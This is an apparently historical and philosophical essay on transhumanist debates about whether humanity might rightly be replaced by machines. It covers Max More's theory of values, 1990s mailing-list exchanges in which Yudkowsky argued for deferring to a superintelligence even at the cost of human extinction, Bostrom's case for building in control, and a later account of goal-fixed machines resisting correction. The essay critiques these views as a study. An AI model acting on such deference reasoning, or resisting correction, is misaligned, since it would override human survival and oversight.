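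Max More needed a way to tell values from other desires, such as a fondness for lemon meringue pie. He adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Stephen White. Suppose you have a pill that can add, remove, strengthen or weaken any desire you have for its own sake. You can decide how to use it only on the basis of your other desires. You would remove a desire that conflicted with many others, even if it was your strongest. An alcoholic might remove the craving for drink because it conflicts with wanting health, a job and good relationships. In this account, your values are the desires that would remain and that many of your other desires support, together with your deepest commitments.

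White thought some commitments were unconditional and would always take priority. Max More doubted this. A person who has sworn never to lie to a friend may learn that total honesty can be cruel and soften the rule for reasons of their own. People can therefore revise their values without betraying them. Successors who had revised human values could likewise pass the values criterion, provided they had done so for reasons humans would accept and had not simply stopped caring about those values.

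In chapter 4 of *The Diachronic Self*, More tested his theory on an example by the philosopher Raymond Martin. In the example, a painless and almost instantaneous operation can turn you into the person you most want to be. You might become more patient, generous, intelligent, strong and beautiful, but you would lose some of your memories, and the more you improved, the more you would lose. Martin expected most people to accept even if they would no longer be themselves afterwards. He concluded that we care more about becoming who we want to be than about continuing to exist.

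Max More agreed that many people would have the operation, but he thought most of them would survive it. They would lose memories, which he thought mattered little to survival, and gain abilities, which need not replace anything they already had. He wrote that "our values form the core of our identity," and he thought people would keep their values because they would use them to choose their ideal selves. Someone who values honesty, for example, would not want to become a liar.

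Max More allowed for exceptions, such as people with weak or poorly integrated values, who might choose an ideal self that had almost nothing in common with them. Even some ordinary people might have to give up so much besides their values that a different person would replace them, and some would choose this anyway. He took this to show that "we care most about the continuation of our values", and less about our identity as a whole.

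This conclusion goes further than the Extropians needed. Someone who would accept being replaced by a better person with the same values cares about something that another being can carry on. If a surgeon's replacement person can carry it on, perhaps the machines that humans build with human values (case B) can too. But More's example concerns an individual's own future, and two parts of his theory make it hard to extend to a species.

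More (2014) argued that stages of one person must be causally connected, though the causes can be abnormal, unreliable or indirect. An alien who happened to share all your values would not be you. Machines with human values would be causally connected to humans, but the connection would be to humanity in general and would depend on the decisions of engineers.

More told a story about the wrong kind of cause. Sarah intends to read all of Aristotle but gives up. A fanatic named Dr Megalos hears about this, imprisons her and makes her read the books on pain of death. Her original intention is gone, and she reads them only because he wants her to and she wants to live. To carry on human kindness, a machine would likewise have to care about people, not just act kindly because its makers would otherwise switch it off.

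The other difficulty is that humanity is not much like a person. More described a person as a reasonably well-integrated system of beliefs, desires, values and abilities, and he thought that someone with badly integrated desires has few real values. Humanity, which includes both monks and arms dealers, has no single set of desires for deciding what to keep, so by More's standard it may have very few values of its own.

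Even a single person may be less unified than More supposed. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism and Personal Identity*, noted that radical empiricists since Hume have questioned whether a discrete, persistent self exists, and wrote that transhumanists had yet to grapple with these doubts. This criticism is a little unfair to More, who never assumed an unchanging self. But his argument requires most people to have well-integrated values, and he gave little evidence that they do.

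### How much may a person change?

More called his view transformationism. It holds that people can reasonably care about a future self far more than the number of links between them would suggest. They may do so because they value their life as a whole or because the future self is closer to their ideal.

He compared two futures, several decades away, in each of which you keep 40 per cent of your present attributes. In one, you have lost your faults and gained qualities you admire. In the other, your abilities have declined and you have become someone who horrifies you. You are equally connected to both future selves, but you would save more money for the first, so your concern for a future self can depend on more than identity. The same may be true of a lineage. The biological descendants in case D could be continuous with us by every ordinary standard and still give us little reason to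 be pleased about them.

More also measured connectedness only by how much of the earlier self survives in the later one, ignoring how much of the later self is new. By this measure, a person can survive enormous growth. His own ideal was a future self that kept nearly everything he liked about himself, as a small part of something "magnificently grander". But such a small part might have no influence.

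Max More judged how central a trait is partly by how many other traits depend on it and by whether it takes priority when they conflict. A value that a posthuman merely stored without acting on it would rank low by both criteria.

More's third reason for caring about a distant future self, that some people value self-transformation itself, is harder to reconcile with the survival of values. He thought that people who value it more strongly can change more without losing what matters to them, and that they might willingly give up "even some of our other values". He broke this attitude down into optimism, enjoyment of experiments and novelty, tolerance of uncertainty, willingness to take responsibility, and a desire for autonomy. He also linked it to critical and imaginative thinking.

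This is nearly a list of the Extropian Principles. If More's theory is right, the Principles describe the kind of person who can change the most and still survive, because they make very little essential to who that person is. More thought that perhaps only "certain open-ended values", such as the wish to keep improving, would persist in people who live extremely long lives. Bernal considered much the same thing, daring and experiment, the essential quality of life. A committed self-transformer could stop loving their children and might not count this as a failure to survive.

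More could reply that the person would never choose such a change, since each step has to look like an improvement by the values of whoever takes it. But this protects values only one step at a time. After a thousand steps, the values used to judge each change will have changed too, and the theory allows a series of sensible revisions to end somewhere the original person would have hated.

More did limit the speed of change. Suppose someone replaces 40 per cent of their characteristics every day. They keep 60 per cent each day, which satisfies Parfit's test, but after four days only about an eighth of the original characteristics remain. More doubted that anyone could survive this, unless the changes left their core values mostly intact. He replaced Parfit's fixed percentage with the requirement that change stay within the person's capacity to assimilate it. Beyond that point the self would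 fragment, and someone else, or nobody, would take its place. He called this "being replaced" and the gradual alternative "becoming".

### Merging with machines

The Extropians expected people to absorb their technology. In 1996 More wrote that they would co-evolve with the products of their minds, "finally merging with our intelligent technology in a posthuman synthesis". Two years later he wrote of "integrating our intelligent technology into ourselves". The earlier wording leaves open whether either side would absorb the other, but in the later wording humans absorb the technology.

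Other revisions suggest the same thing, although they may have had other causes. In 1996 More mentioned uploading and reported that some Extropians expected a Singularity. He left both out in 1998, saying he was deliberately not specifying particular technologies. In 2003 he dropped artificial intelligence from his list of technologies that would speed up the transformation, but kept intelligent agents and artificial life.

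In his dissertation, More proposed a test for when a machine has become part of someone. He asked why his muscles are part of him and a forklift truck is not, even if he is trapped somewhere and needs the truck to reach food. The truck needs fuel from him, but anyone else could supply it just as easily, whereas nobody could easily take over what his blood and bones do for his muscles. He concluded that something is part of a person when the two support each other, exchange feedback, return to balance after a disturbance and adapt to each other.

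He then imagined that his muscles were wasting away and that he wore a powered exoskeleton in their place. If he strapped it on and controlled it by voice, it would remain a tool. If surgeons connected it to his nervous system, it would more plausibly be part of him. If it also grew stronger and more accurate with practice, he would be about as integrated with it as he had been with his muscles.

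Max More distinguished this kind of enhancement from supplementation, which changes only the conditions in which somebody acts. For example, a runner who trains for six months and cuts her 100-metre time from 14 seconds to 12.5 has enhanced her ability. A strong wind that helps another runner finish in 13 seconds only supplements his, and he is no faster than before once the wind drops.

By this test, an artificial intelligence that worked equally well without its user would be a supplement, or another agent. Moravec's robots, which can maintain and improve themselves without help, are not parts of anyone. More's posthuman synthesis would require intelligent machines to stay dependent on the people who use them, and the machines' makers would have little commercial reason to build them that way if independent machines did better work.

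Mutual dependence also does not settle which part of the mind is in control. If the artificial part did most of the thinking and won every internal conflict, the human values might survive but have little influence. More's own standard of centrality would then suggest that the person was being replaced, even if the operation had gone smoothly.

### Spontaneous order

Under the 1990 definition, values should guide the evolution of intelligent life, but the Extropians did not want anyone to direct it centrally. In 1996 More described spontaneous orders, which are patterns that arise from many separate actions without a planner. His examples included biological evolution, ecosystems, brain function and the free market. He argued that prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather, and that societies are too complex for any group of experts to control. He wanted to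 take power away from such experts and spread it among autonomous agents.

Such an order still needs some common rules. Telepolis' *New Enlightenment* gives universal, stable property rules as an example. Within those rules, people could build whatever structures they liked.

The two demands are compatible if each person guides only their own transformation. On this reading, the Extropians wanted each posthuman to keep the values of the human it had once been, rather than inherit a single set of human values. This avoids the question of whose values should count, which troubles anyone who wants to give a machine "human values". But it also leaves nobody responsible for the overall mix of values. If people who cared little about friendship or art prospered and multiplied, the future might contain less of both, even though everyone had chosen freely.

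Max More had reason to worry about this. In 1996 he listed evolution among the spontaneous orders he admired, but in 1998 he wrote that it had left humans with "animalistic urges and emotions" that lead to hostility and domination. Moravec's Exes also live in something close to a spontaneous order, with nobody in charge, and they eat their slower neighbours.

More would have objected that the Exes are not following the rules. The Extropians opposed coercion, and eating someone is an extreme form of it. When More replaced Spontaneous Order with Open Society in 1998, he put more weight on the rule of law and on critical discussion of institutions. He wrote that better ideas should emerge through "creation, mutation, and critical selection". People can criticise an idea and reject it before it harms them, whereas in natural selection the losers die. This makes an open society safer than evolution,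 provided the law can restrain beings much more capable than the people who wrote it.

Machines built from scratch do not fit this scheme well. A person arrives at the posthuman stage with values already in place, but somebody has to choose a new machine's values. If one committee chose for everyone, it would be the kind of central authority that More rejected. If many builders chose separately, and one bad machine could do irreversible harm, the result would depend on the least careful builder. More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but he also promised not to stifle evolutionary advancement, and the Principles do not explain what to do when these commitments conflict.

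### Who counts morally?

Transhumanists from several countries drew up the Transhumanist Declaration in 1998. It calls for the well-being of all sentience, including humans, artificial intellects, posthumans and non-human animals. The Extropian Principles of the same year focus more narrowly on persons who direct their own lives and respect the rights of others. A being that can suffer but cannot plan or bargain has a clearer place in the Declaration than in the Principles.

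The World Transhumanist Association's 2003 FAQ defined transhumanism as a movement to improve "the human condition" by ending ageing and enhancing human capacities. It left out More's clause about guiding values. Although the definition was about improving humans, Bostrom, who wrote the FAQ, also allowed for posthumans that had never been human. In 1996 More had described only posthumans who began as humans and transformed themselves, and he did not say whether a machine that had never been human could also qualify.

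Neither the Declaration's concern for artificial intellects nor Bostrom's broad definition makes such machines successors we should welcome. A being counts morally if it has interests that others should respect. Dogs count in this way, though nobody expects them to carry on what humanity cares about. A sentient machine with alien goals would also deserve decent treatment, but that would not be a reason to give it control of the future.

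## Why did early Singularitarians accept that humanity might be replaced?

In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it could be right to give a machine control of the future even if it did not share our goals, because a mind much more intelligent than ours might know better what is worth doing. If it concluded that humanity should disappear, he was prepared to accept that conclusion. He was seventeen when he first defended these ideas on the extropians list and twenty when he published his *Singularitarian Principles*. He later repudiated the position.

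Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, defined a Singularitarian as someone who considers it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and works towards it. An older definition covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity in history. He disclaimed any authority over other Singularitarians. Several of the people who argued with him on the list also wanted superhuman intelligence, but disagreed with him about whether humanity's death would be an acceptable consequence.

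### The Interim Meaning of Life

Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, in *Sites*, a short message to the list that November. In the essay, he tried to convince readers that they could not comprehend beings smarter than humans and that discussing life after the Singularity was futile. He also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

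A list member called Twirlip asked why the meaning of life should be the same for every observer. "My meaning of a chicken's life is to feed me," Twirlip wrote. Yudkowsky began his reply of 3 December by describing how goals depend on one another. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow their nose, and blows their nose to stop an itch. Each goal is justified by the next, until the chain ends in something that evolution or upbringing installed and the person has never questioned.

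He thought a real meaning of life would have to be a goal that justifies itself, much as a First Cause would need no earlier cause, so it would not depend on who was asking. Any mind that questioned all its goals would look for this meaning and, if it had not yet found it, try to become intelligent enough to do so. He concluded that "the Powers", his usual name for superintelligences, would be ethical. The Powers would know if our lives had objective meaning, and if our lives had none, he didn't care, ethically speaking, whether we got "ground up for spare atoms". At this point he believed that our lives did have meaning and that the Powers would leave us alive.

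Yudkowsky's comparison with a First Cause doesn't establish his conclusion, because even if every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, the farmer's and the chicken's can stop in different places. He also made the conclusion conditional on the meaning of life being able to override a Power's built-in goals, and most of the later argument was about that condition.

### "Giving birth to something greater"

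On 7 September 1998, a few days before he turned nineteen, Yudkowsky (1998) told the list in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he had got large chunks of the 1996 essay wrong. He had assumed that if the Powers were ethical he would survive and become one of them, and he now found this belief "suspiciously malleable to my own desires". He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but he no longer thought this would stop them from taking us apart, and he accepted that simple efficiency might require it.

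He asked whether it was "so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater" and so gives meaning to all our dead ancestors. He reasoned that every earlier generation had died and that humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years. He saw no special tragedy in this happening to him rather than to somebody else.

However, earlier generations usually left children who carried on what their parents cared about. If humanity dies, only the "something greater" can do that. The comparison with ordinary death therefore depends on what makes the new being greater, which Yudkowsky did not explain. His metaphor of birth also suggests that a successor must descend from us, but he did not require this. Moravec took comfort in thinking that the robots would be our children, whereas Yudkowsky's reasoning would apply equally well to a superintelligence built by aliens.

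The idea that humanity might be replaced seems to have appealed to early Singularitarians partly because it was unwelcome. Yudkowsky wrote that a good philosophy contradicts you, because one that always agrees with your wishes is probably a rationalisation. This is a sensible warning, but an unpleasant belief can also be false.

In *Singularity Analysis*, another essay from that year, Yudkowsky (1998) reduced humanity's fate to three questions about superintelligences: whether they would need our atoms, whether they would value humans, and, if they did, whether they would upgrade us even if we didn't want it. If they needed atoms and didn't value humans, we would be dead. If they valued humans but wouldn't force the upgrade, we could live on as we are until we chose to grow up. He wrote that there were excellent arguments on both sides of every question, that these arguments changed from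 month to month, and that he had no idea what the answers were.

### Why a superintelligence's verdict should outrank ours

Yudkowsky was willing to live with this ignorance because he thought the right answers mattered more than the answers that favoured us. His essays and posts from 1998 contain an argument that can be reconstructed as follows:

1. There may be an objective good, which no human yet knows.
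2. A much greater intelligence is likelier than we are to discover it.
3. Once it has discovered the good, it will act on it.
4. Where its verdict conflicts with ours, we should therefore defer to it.

On 2 December, Yudkowsky (1998) defended the idea of an objective good to Paul Hughes, a list member who put his own survival first. Yudkowsky suspected that the goals we reach by thinking correspond to something real, just as what we see usually corresponds to physical objects. Choosing the wrong goal would then be like having a hallucination. He argued that evolution had selected for the wish to survive, so anyone who made survival their first priority was only embracing "genetic puppet strings".

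Bostrom objected that we already know some moral truths, and that probably everyone on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. Yudkowsky would not claim to know even this. He put the probability that such torture is "not right" at 90 per cent or more, and added that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. Bostrom thought we should take the moral truths we know into account when deciding how hard to push for the Singularity. For example, if waiting one year would greatly improve everyone's chances of surviving, we should wait. Yudkowsky replied that he did not morally care when the Singularity happened, as long as it came within a thousand years or so. He was in a hurry because he thought humanity might destroy itself first.

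In *Singularity Analysis* he gave a moderate probability to there being no objective good, but thought he could ignore this possibility when deciding what to do, because no choice would then be better than another. He set it aside too quickly. In his message to Hughes, he wrote that if there were no real answers, his own were "as good as anyone's". Hughes's wish to stay alive would then be as good as anyone's too, and Hughes would have an ordinary reason to oppose a machine that might kill him.

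The claim that greater intelligence is more likely to find the good is easier to accept if there is a good to be discovered. When Bostrom suggested that human morality might be arbitrary and still be binding on humans, Yudkowsky answered with a parody in which someone five hundred years ago defends the flat Earth as a human opinion that needs no further support. People have corrected many mistakes by learning more, and he saw no reason why ethics should be different.

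Yudkowsky then had to explain why a machine would act on what it had learned. In *Singularity Analysis* he argued that a machine that repeatedly redesigns itself will keep only those goals that survive every redesign. Even if it starts afresh, it will arrive again at any goal that its beliefs and other goals support. But if it ever drops a goal that programmers imposed without such support, nothing will bring that goal back. He gave an 85 per cent chance that beyond some level of intelligence the rational goals were certain to win, and he made fun of people who expected to go on enjoying chocolate after the Singularity.

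If all this is right, nobody has to check a successor's values separately. Yudkowsky thought that "questions of morality are questions of truth", so an ability to discover truths would include an ability to discover what is good. A sufficiently intelligent machine would have the right values because it was intelligent, and any successor that met the capacities criterion would also meet the values criterion. Case C, in which abler machines have goals unrelated to ours, would then not be a disaster, because the difference would only show how badly we had misunderstood what is worth wanting.

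Yudkowsky did not think he had abandoned human judgement completely. On 7 December, Yudkowsky (1998) described the outcome he had predicted as one "that we ourselves would approve if we were intelligent enough". This resembles the values criterion, except that the criterion starts from human concerns and asks where reflection would take them, whereas his machine would start from nothing and discard whatever it could not justify. If ethics resembles arithmetic, both methods reach the same conclusion. But if reflection mostly works out what a mind already cares about, a machine could reason well and still reach a conclusion that no human would approve, however intelligent the human became.

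### Can a mind know the good and ignore it?

This argument depends mostly on the premise that a superintelligence will do what it understands to be good. Without that premise, a machine could understand morality better than any philosopher and still not act on it, and we would have no reason to defer to what it did.

Bostrom disputed this step of the argument in a message that Yudkowsky (1998) answered on 6 December. He noted that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He agreed that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise good and bad, but treated whether it would be motivated to act accordingly as a separate question. He therefore wanted to build strong moral drives into superintelligences and link these to a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

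Yudkowsky mostly attacked this remedy and did not address the objection. He asked Bostrom to define "human", and imagined a machine with too rigid a definition. It would keep people alive and screaming for countless years, forbidding them to upload or even relieve their boredom. He would have preferred a quick death. He estimated a 1 per cent chance that such controls could bring about a paradise where the alternative was extermination. He wrote that programmers should make an AI seek correct answers, and not give it "a particular set of answers".

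But wanting correct answers is also a goal, and programmers would have to build it in. A machine that doesn't care whether its goals are justified has no reason to drop the unjustified ones. Similarly, people can only decide how to use More's desire-changing pill based on the desires they already have. Yudkowsky's stability argument assumes a machine that already wants its goals to be rational, so the argument cannot show that every intelligent machine will come to want this.

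He had seen part of the danger. On 4 December he told Bostrom that if the superintelligences were not bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", and that he saw no way to find out whether they would be except by trying it. But if the experiment went badly, nobody would be left to learn from it.

Bostrom (1998) replied on 7 December that people should define a moral system that valued their own survival and their gradual change into posthumans, and then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. The machine could work out how people had meant the system to apply to particular cases. He suggested a clause that would let humans or their descendants democratically overrule other parts of the system. Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, and Bostrom proposed to climb on while it was still slow and take the driver's seat.

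Bostrom also offered a moral argument for someone who shared Yudkowsky's doubts. Keeping a few inefficient humans alive would use very little of the universe's vast resources. If a selfish superintelligence destroyed human life and that life turned out to have great moral value, the loss would be far worse than anything Hitler did. Yudkowsky's uncertainty about what is good was therefore a reason to protect humans. Even if it were slightly immoral to favour human survival, Bostrom thought we should do so simply because we want to survive, and he refused to help "engineer our own martyrdom".

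Yudkowsky had already ruled out this kind of insurance in his message of 6 December. Bostrom had asked to make sure that superintelligences would be kind to humans, and Yudkowsky replied that doing so would be as immoral as torturing little children to death, and more certainly evil. Only two days before, he had declined to say he knew that torture was wrong, so it is hard to see how he could be so certain here.

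Bostrom made the stronger argument about motivation, but neither he nor Yudkowsky knew how to give a machine any lasting desire. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if people got the values wrong, Bostrom conceded that humanity might not survive. He hoped to use the Christmas holiday to write a paper on controlling superintelligence.

### Replies from people who wanted to go themselves

Other members of the list cared less about whether superintelligence would be moral than about whether they would survive. Paul Hughes said his allegiance was first to himself, then to the part of humanity he cared about most, and then to the Singularity. He wanted higher intelligence as "a transformation of my ego rather than a deletion of it", and saw no reason to give up his life so that a greater intelligence could evolve.

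Yudkowsky answered on 4 December that he had never proposed to exterminate anyone, but had only said that extermination might be ethically correct and that he would "default to the opinions of superintelligence", even if this led to our deaths. He would be perfectly happy if humans could grow slowly into Powers. He believed that early modern humans had exterminated the Neanderthals, and said that if he could go back and decide whether this should happen, he would not know what to choose. He wanted to leave such decisions to minds better than ours. Assuming that meaning exists at all, he gave a 98 per cent probability that the Singularity was good and a 40 per cent probability that human awareness was good.

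Hughes replied two days later that the Borg in *Star Trek*, who absorb other species into a collective mind, are far more advanced than we are, but he would rather resist them and pursue higher intelligence on his own terms. He added that an atomic bomb is more powerful than a firecracker but isn't necessarily a good thing. The bomb comparison misses part of Yudkowsky's argument, because a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, can think about ethics. The Borg can think too, so they are a fair, though fictional, example of intelligence without decency.

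A member who posted as den Otter openly argued from self-interest. In September 1998 he urged transhumanists to acquire wealth, set up a research facility and create superintelligence by uploading and augmenting humans. By March 1999 he would accept only a Singularity in which he himself transcended. He wrote that any Power other than oneself was an unacceptable threat, because a human could not predict it and would be at its mercy. He recommended moving to Mars if necessary, and delaying the Singularity until one was ready, almost regardless of the consequences. He would ignore objective morality if it required his death.

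Den Otter had a good argument for putting survival first: staying alive gives you more time to think about philosophical questions, including whether morality is objective, and you can't reconsider if you've let a superintelligence kill you. But his rule that everyone should fear any Power other than themselves also gives everyone else good reason to stop him from becoming one. Yudkowsky had asked him in September whether he was sure that he was one of the Chosen, and said that he trusted humans even less than he trusted AIs.

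Max More joined the discussion in the summer of 1999. He did not think total control was desirable, even if he held it himself. He considered omnipotence a religious fantasy and thought that even superpowerful beings should benefit from cooperation and exchange. He preferred enhancing human intelligence to building independent superintelligences, although he agreed that people should deal with them from a position of strength. He wrote that he had no interest in being superseded and wanted to "*become* something better."

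Den Otter saw no reason why a mind that can expand itself at will would need peers, since it could make more computing modules or create new minds for company. Yudkowsky agreed with him in a post of 1 August. More's defence of cooperation, like Moravec's argument from reputation, gives reason to protect only those who have something to offer. More had a better argument against giving anyone total control, which was that mistakes do less damage when other agents are strong enough to resist them.

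Den Otter had also reported that Moravec sincerely thought it right for AIs to replace us. Yudkowsky wrote in the same post that, if this was true, Moravec was second-guessing the superintelligences like everyone else, only "on the opposite side". Yudkowsky said he would act against anyone who tried to program human extinction into the first AIs, just as he would against anyone who insisted on our survival at all costs. He said he served "an unspecified that-which-is-right", and did not think it was his job to care whether the AIs replaced us or uploaded us.

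### The fear of a war

Yudkowsky also had a practical argument that did not depend on objective morality. He expected nanotechnology, which would build things from individual atoms, to lead to a war that could destroy humanity. In March 1999 he gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. His realistic estimates were war before 2015 and an AI capable of improving itself to superintelligence in 2020. He called whether the Powers would treat us well a "fifty-fifty coinflip", but he thought this happy outcome was about ten times as likely as all the others combined.

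Yudkowsky thought that uploading humans first would take too long. On 23 July 1999, he estimated that nanotechnology would become possible in 2015, AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040, with uploading available to the average person only in 2060. Waiting for everyone to upload would therefore mean preventing a nanotechnological war for 45 years. Den Otter had called the AI route reckless to the point of being suicidal, and Yudkowsky replied that he used almost the same words about slowing the Singularity down. When Hughes complained that many AI researchers did not have our best interests in mind, Yudkowsky asked to be counted among them, since he had openly declared that "my first allegiance is not to humanity".

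Someone whose first allegiance was to humanity could still have accepted the practical argument. If war was otherwise almost certain, even odds of surviving the AI were better. But the argument depended on dates that turned out to be wrong, as 2015 passed without such a war. It also gave no reason to leave human survival out of the AI's goals, since someone who has to gamble on a machine should still try to improve the odds. Yudkowsky refused to do so because he believed human preferences would corrupt the machine's search for the truth.

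### Apotheosis and the Shiva-Singularity

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, dated 1 January 2000 and revised in April 2001, Yudkowsky hoped for a future he called Apotheosis, by which he meant endless growth in mind, intelligence and strength of personality for every human being. He wrote that he had become involved to heal the planet. About 150,000 people died every day, and he wanted to permanently end death, cruelty, poverty and despair. He also hoped his four grandparents would live to see it.

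His "Principle of Globalism" required Singularitarians to be willing to share the fate of other humans. Someone who wanted to be the first upload and leave everyone else behind was a "posthumanist", not a Singularitarian. People could join seeking godhood if they believed it was available to everyone, and could expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity if they expected it to exterminate them too. This requirement would probably have excluded den Otter.

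Yudkowsky named the worst case the "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction. He wrote that even if people somehow learned that every superintelligence would wipe them out, they might all still have reason to want one. "Dying in the creation of something better" seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He found this outcome much less attractive than Apotheosis, but believed people would think more clearly about the future once they had faced the possibility.

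The comparison with old age leaves out the years people would otherwise have lived, and the children who would have outlived them. It also assumes that the new beings would be better. Yudkowsky defended this assumption with what he called the sovereignty of intelligence. Whenever we argue about ethics, he wrote, we use ideas that almost everyone before us lacked, and so admit that they, including his own past selves, would have got the answer wrong. But these are all cases of humans learning from other humans with much the same emotions and needs. They show that people can improve their values by thinking, but they are little evidence about a mind that began with none of our concerns.

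By the 2001 revision he was less certain. He now thought it "probably true" that superintelligent meant super-ethical, but that no one knew whether this would include anything like kindness or love. The invention of what he called Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated". Such an AI might respect the choices of all sentient minds. He still refused to hope for an Apotheosis that went against the ultimate good, but if there was no objective morality, Apotheosis was the meaning he would choose. In that case it would matter a great deal whether the machine wanted Apotheosis too, so human preferences became relevant again in the case he had earlier left out of his calculations.

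### Kurzweil's human machines

Ray Kurzweil, who made the Singularity famous, did not ask anyone to accept humanity's replacement. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". He also used "singularitarian" more loosely than Yudkowsky, applying it to anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life.

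Kurzweil expected people to merge gradually with their machines. Tiny robots in the brain's capillaries would extend human intelligence, and the machine part of each mind would at least double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same. At that rate, if the two parts began as equals, the machine part would be about a trillion times as powerful after forty years. He accepted that the machine part would predominate, and thought no distinction would remain between human and machine.

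Kurzweil gave two main reasons for calling the new intelligence human. The first was lineage, since it would derive from biological design and continue a civilisation that already combines humans and machines. The second was that it would keep the quality he considered unmistakably human, which is that our species "inherently seeks to extend its physical and mental reach". Bernal and More had also treated the urge to go further as central to what should last. Kurzweil also expected machines to match and then exceed the best human traits, including emotional and moral intelligence, but he offered this mostly as a forecast.

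By these standards, a machine that humans built could count as human even if it expanded through the galaxy in pursuit of a goal we would find worthless. Kurzweil admitted that the Singularity would increase our ability to act on our destructive inclinations, so he did not think that being human in his sense guaranteed good behaviour, but Yudkowsky had been clearer than Kurzweil that everyone might die.

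Kurzweil raised some of the obvious worries in an imaginary conversation. Molly, a woman from 2004, asks what will happen if she stays as she is, and George, a machine intelligence from 2048, promises to be devoted to her. Kurzweil's own character expects the new intelligence to greatly respect its biological heritage, and says that keeping her biological would use only a tiny fraction of the available matter and energy. Molly replies that she will be a "revered pet", and doubts that people's care for the rain forest is an encouraging precedent.

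## Why did Yudkowsky stop expecting superintelligence to be good by itself?

Between 2001 and 2004 Yudkowsky changed his mind about two questions, one factual and one ethical, that he had earlier treated as one. He stopped believing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would arrive at good goals without help. He also stopped treating the good as something any mind might discover, and began to look for it in what humans would value after reflection. Neither change requires the other. In 1998, for example, Bostrom doubted that intelligence brings good motives but still believed in moral truths.

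### Friendly AI becomes the default

In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a member of the extropians list, tried to explain why people like Bill Joy found the list's discussions alarming. He wrote that Yudkowsky had often said humanity's ultimate fate didn't matter, provided it lasted long enough to produce a superintelligence. Another member replied that Yudkowsky must have meant "human-ness", not the people now alive.

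Yudkowsky gratefully accepted this reading in a message of 16 January, and added that he had "changed positions quite a bit over the years". His "default assumption" had moved from objective morality to Friendly AI. He now thought individuals would be able to opt out of the Singularity and that a friendly superintelligence might take extra effort to build, having previously answered no on both points. He had also moved his date for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008.

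Yudkowsky claimed that his other convictions had stayed the same since he first heard the word "Singularity", including the belief that there was no conflict of interest between it and humanity. This is hard to reconcile with what he told Paul Hughes in 1998, that exterminating humanity might be ethically correct. Fehlinger replied the same day that he had read Yudkowsky's web articles since 1997 and could have sworn they told rational people to side with the superintelligence in any such conflict, "because it will know best". Fehlinger remembered correctly, and Yudkowsky's position had changed more than he admitted.

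In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (June 2001), Yudkowsky treated benevolence as something designers have to produce. He discussed a sceptic's story in which an AI, asked to solve a famous mathematical problem, turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. The story alarms people because they immediately recognise this as unfriendly. They make such judgements using complicated mental machinery, and Yudkowsky hoped to build an AI that fully understood it. In 1998 he had expected an AI to work out ethics without relying on it.

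Yudkowsky still deferred to the AI's judgment to some extent. He wrote that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if every programmer had misunderstood what that was, and that people would be more inclined to trust its philosophy than the programmers'. But he said it would also have to match ordinary ideas of friendliness, "such as not killing off humans". In 1998 he had told Bostrom that building in such a requirement would be immoral.

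Yudkowsky's ethical views took longer to change. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), dated 25 January, he tried to show that posthumans need never run out of enjoyable things to do. He conceded that if an objective morality existed, fun would probably have nothing to do with it and the essay would be "totally irrelevant".

### Intelligence as steering

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a post of 25 September 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that his old view collapsed when he understood what he called an optimisation process. The post belongs to a series about his own mistakes, which also includes *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* and which he later collected as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (2017). He warned that he could hardly bear to reread his old writing and was unsure which events had happened in which year, so the documents of 2001 and 2002 are better evidence for the dates.

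Yudkowsky had been writing a science fiction story about a device that narrows the range of possible futures. The device is a mindless physical effect that makes one outcome happen, along with whatever has to happen first. He already had two examples of things that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection, and had thought of them as opposites. The device gave him a third, which made him look for what all three had in common. He decided that each one "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

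This description left out something he had been relying on. When people imagine an agent with a goal, they also imagine that it could wonder whether the goal is wise, or realise that its programmers had meant something else. Nobody imagines this of a mindless device. Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as a model that links possible actions to their outcomes, together with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a score. In the standard notation of decision theory, such a machine chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

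Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*, P is the probability that the action leads to the outcome, and U is the outcome's score. A more intelligent machine has more accurate probabilities and finds better actions. Nothing in the formula improves U.

His new view therefore reversed his old argument about stability. In 1998 he had expected a machine that kept redesigning itself to lose any goal that its other beliefs and goals did not support. But a machine that maximises paperclips will judge a proposed redesign by how many paperclips it would lead to, so it will reject any new goal that would lead to fewer. By 2004 he was worrying that a machine with a fixed utility function would not let anybody correct it.

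The factual change removes the third step of the argument for deference, which was that a superintelligence would act on the good once it had discovered it. As the first two steps claim, there might still be an objective good, and a superintelligence might still be the most likely to discover it. But it could treat the discovery as just another fact about the universe, without acting on it.

Yudkowsky also realized that his 1997 AI design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as "computers without programs to run". He did not explain why in the post, but it was probably because he had wanted the machine to look for a goal that justified itself. Computers and energy are useful for almost any goal, so a machine that never found one that justified itself would keep accumulating them.

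The formula describes an idealised machine, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that human psychology doesn't run on utility functions. A real AI might not either, and its goals might shift as it learned, but they could shift in any direction, so this gives little support to his earlier view. In a short 2007 talk, he described all human beings as occupying one small dot in the space of possible minds, with artificial intelligence as "literally everything else". He said it was pointless to ask what "an AI" would do, because the answer depended on which one people built.

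### The orthogonality thesis

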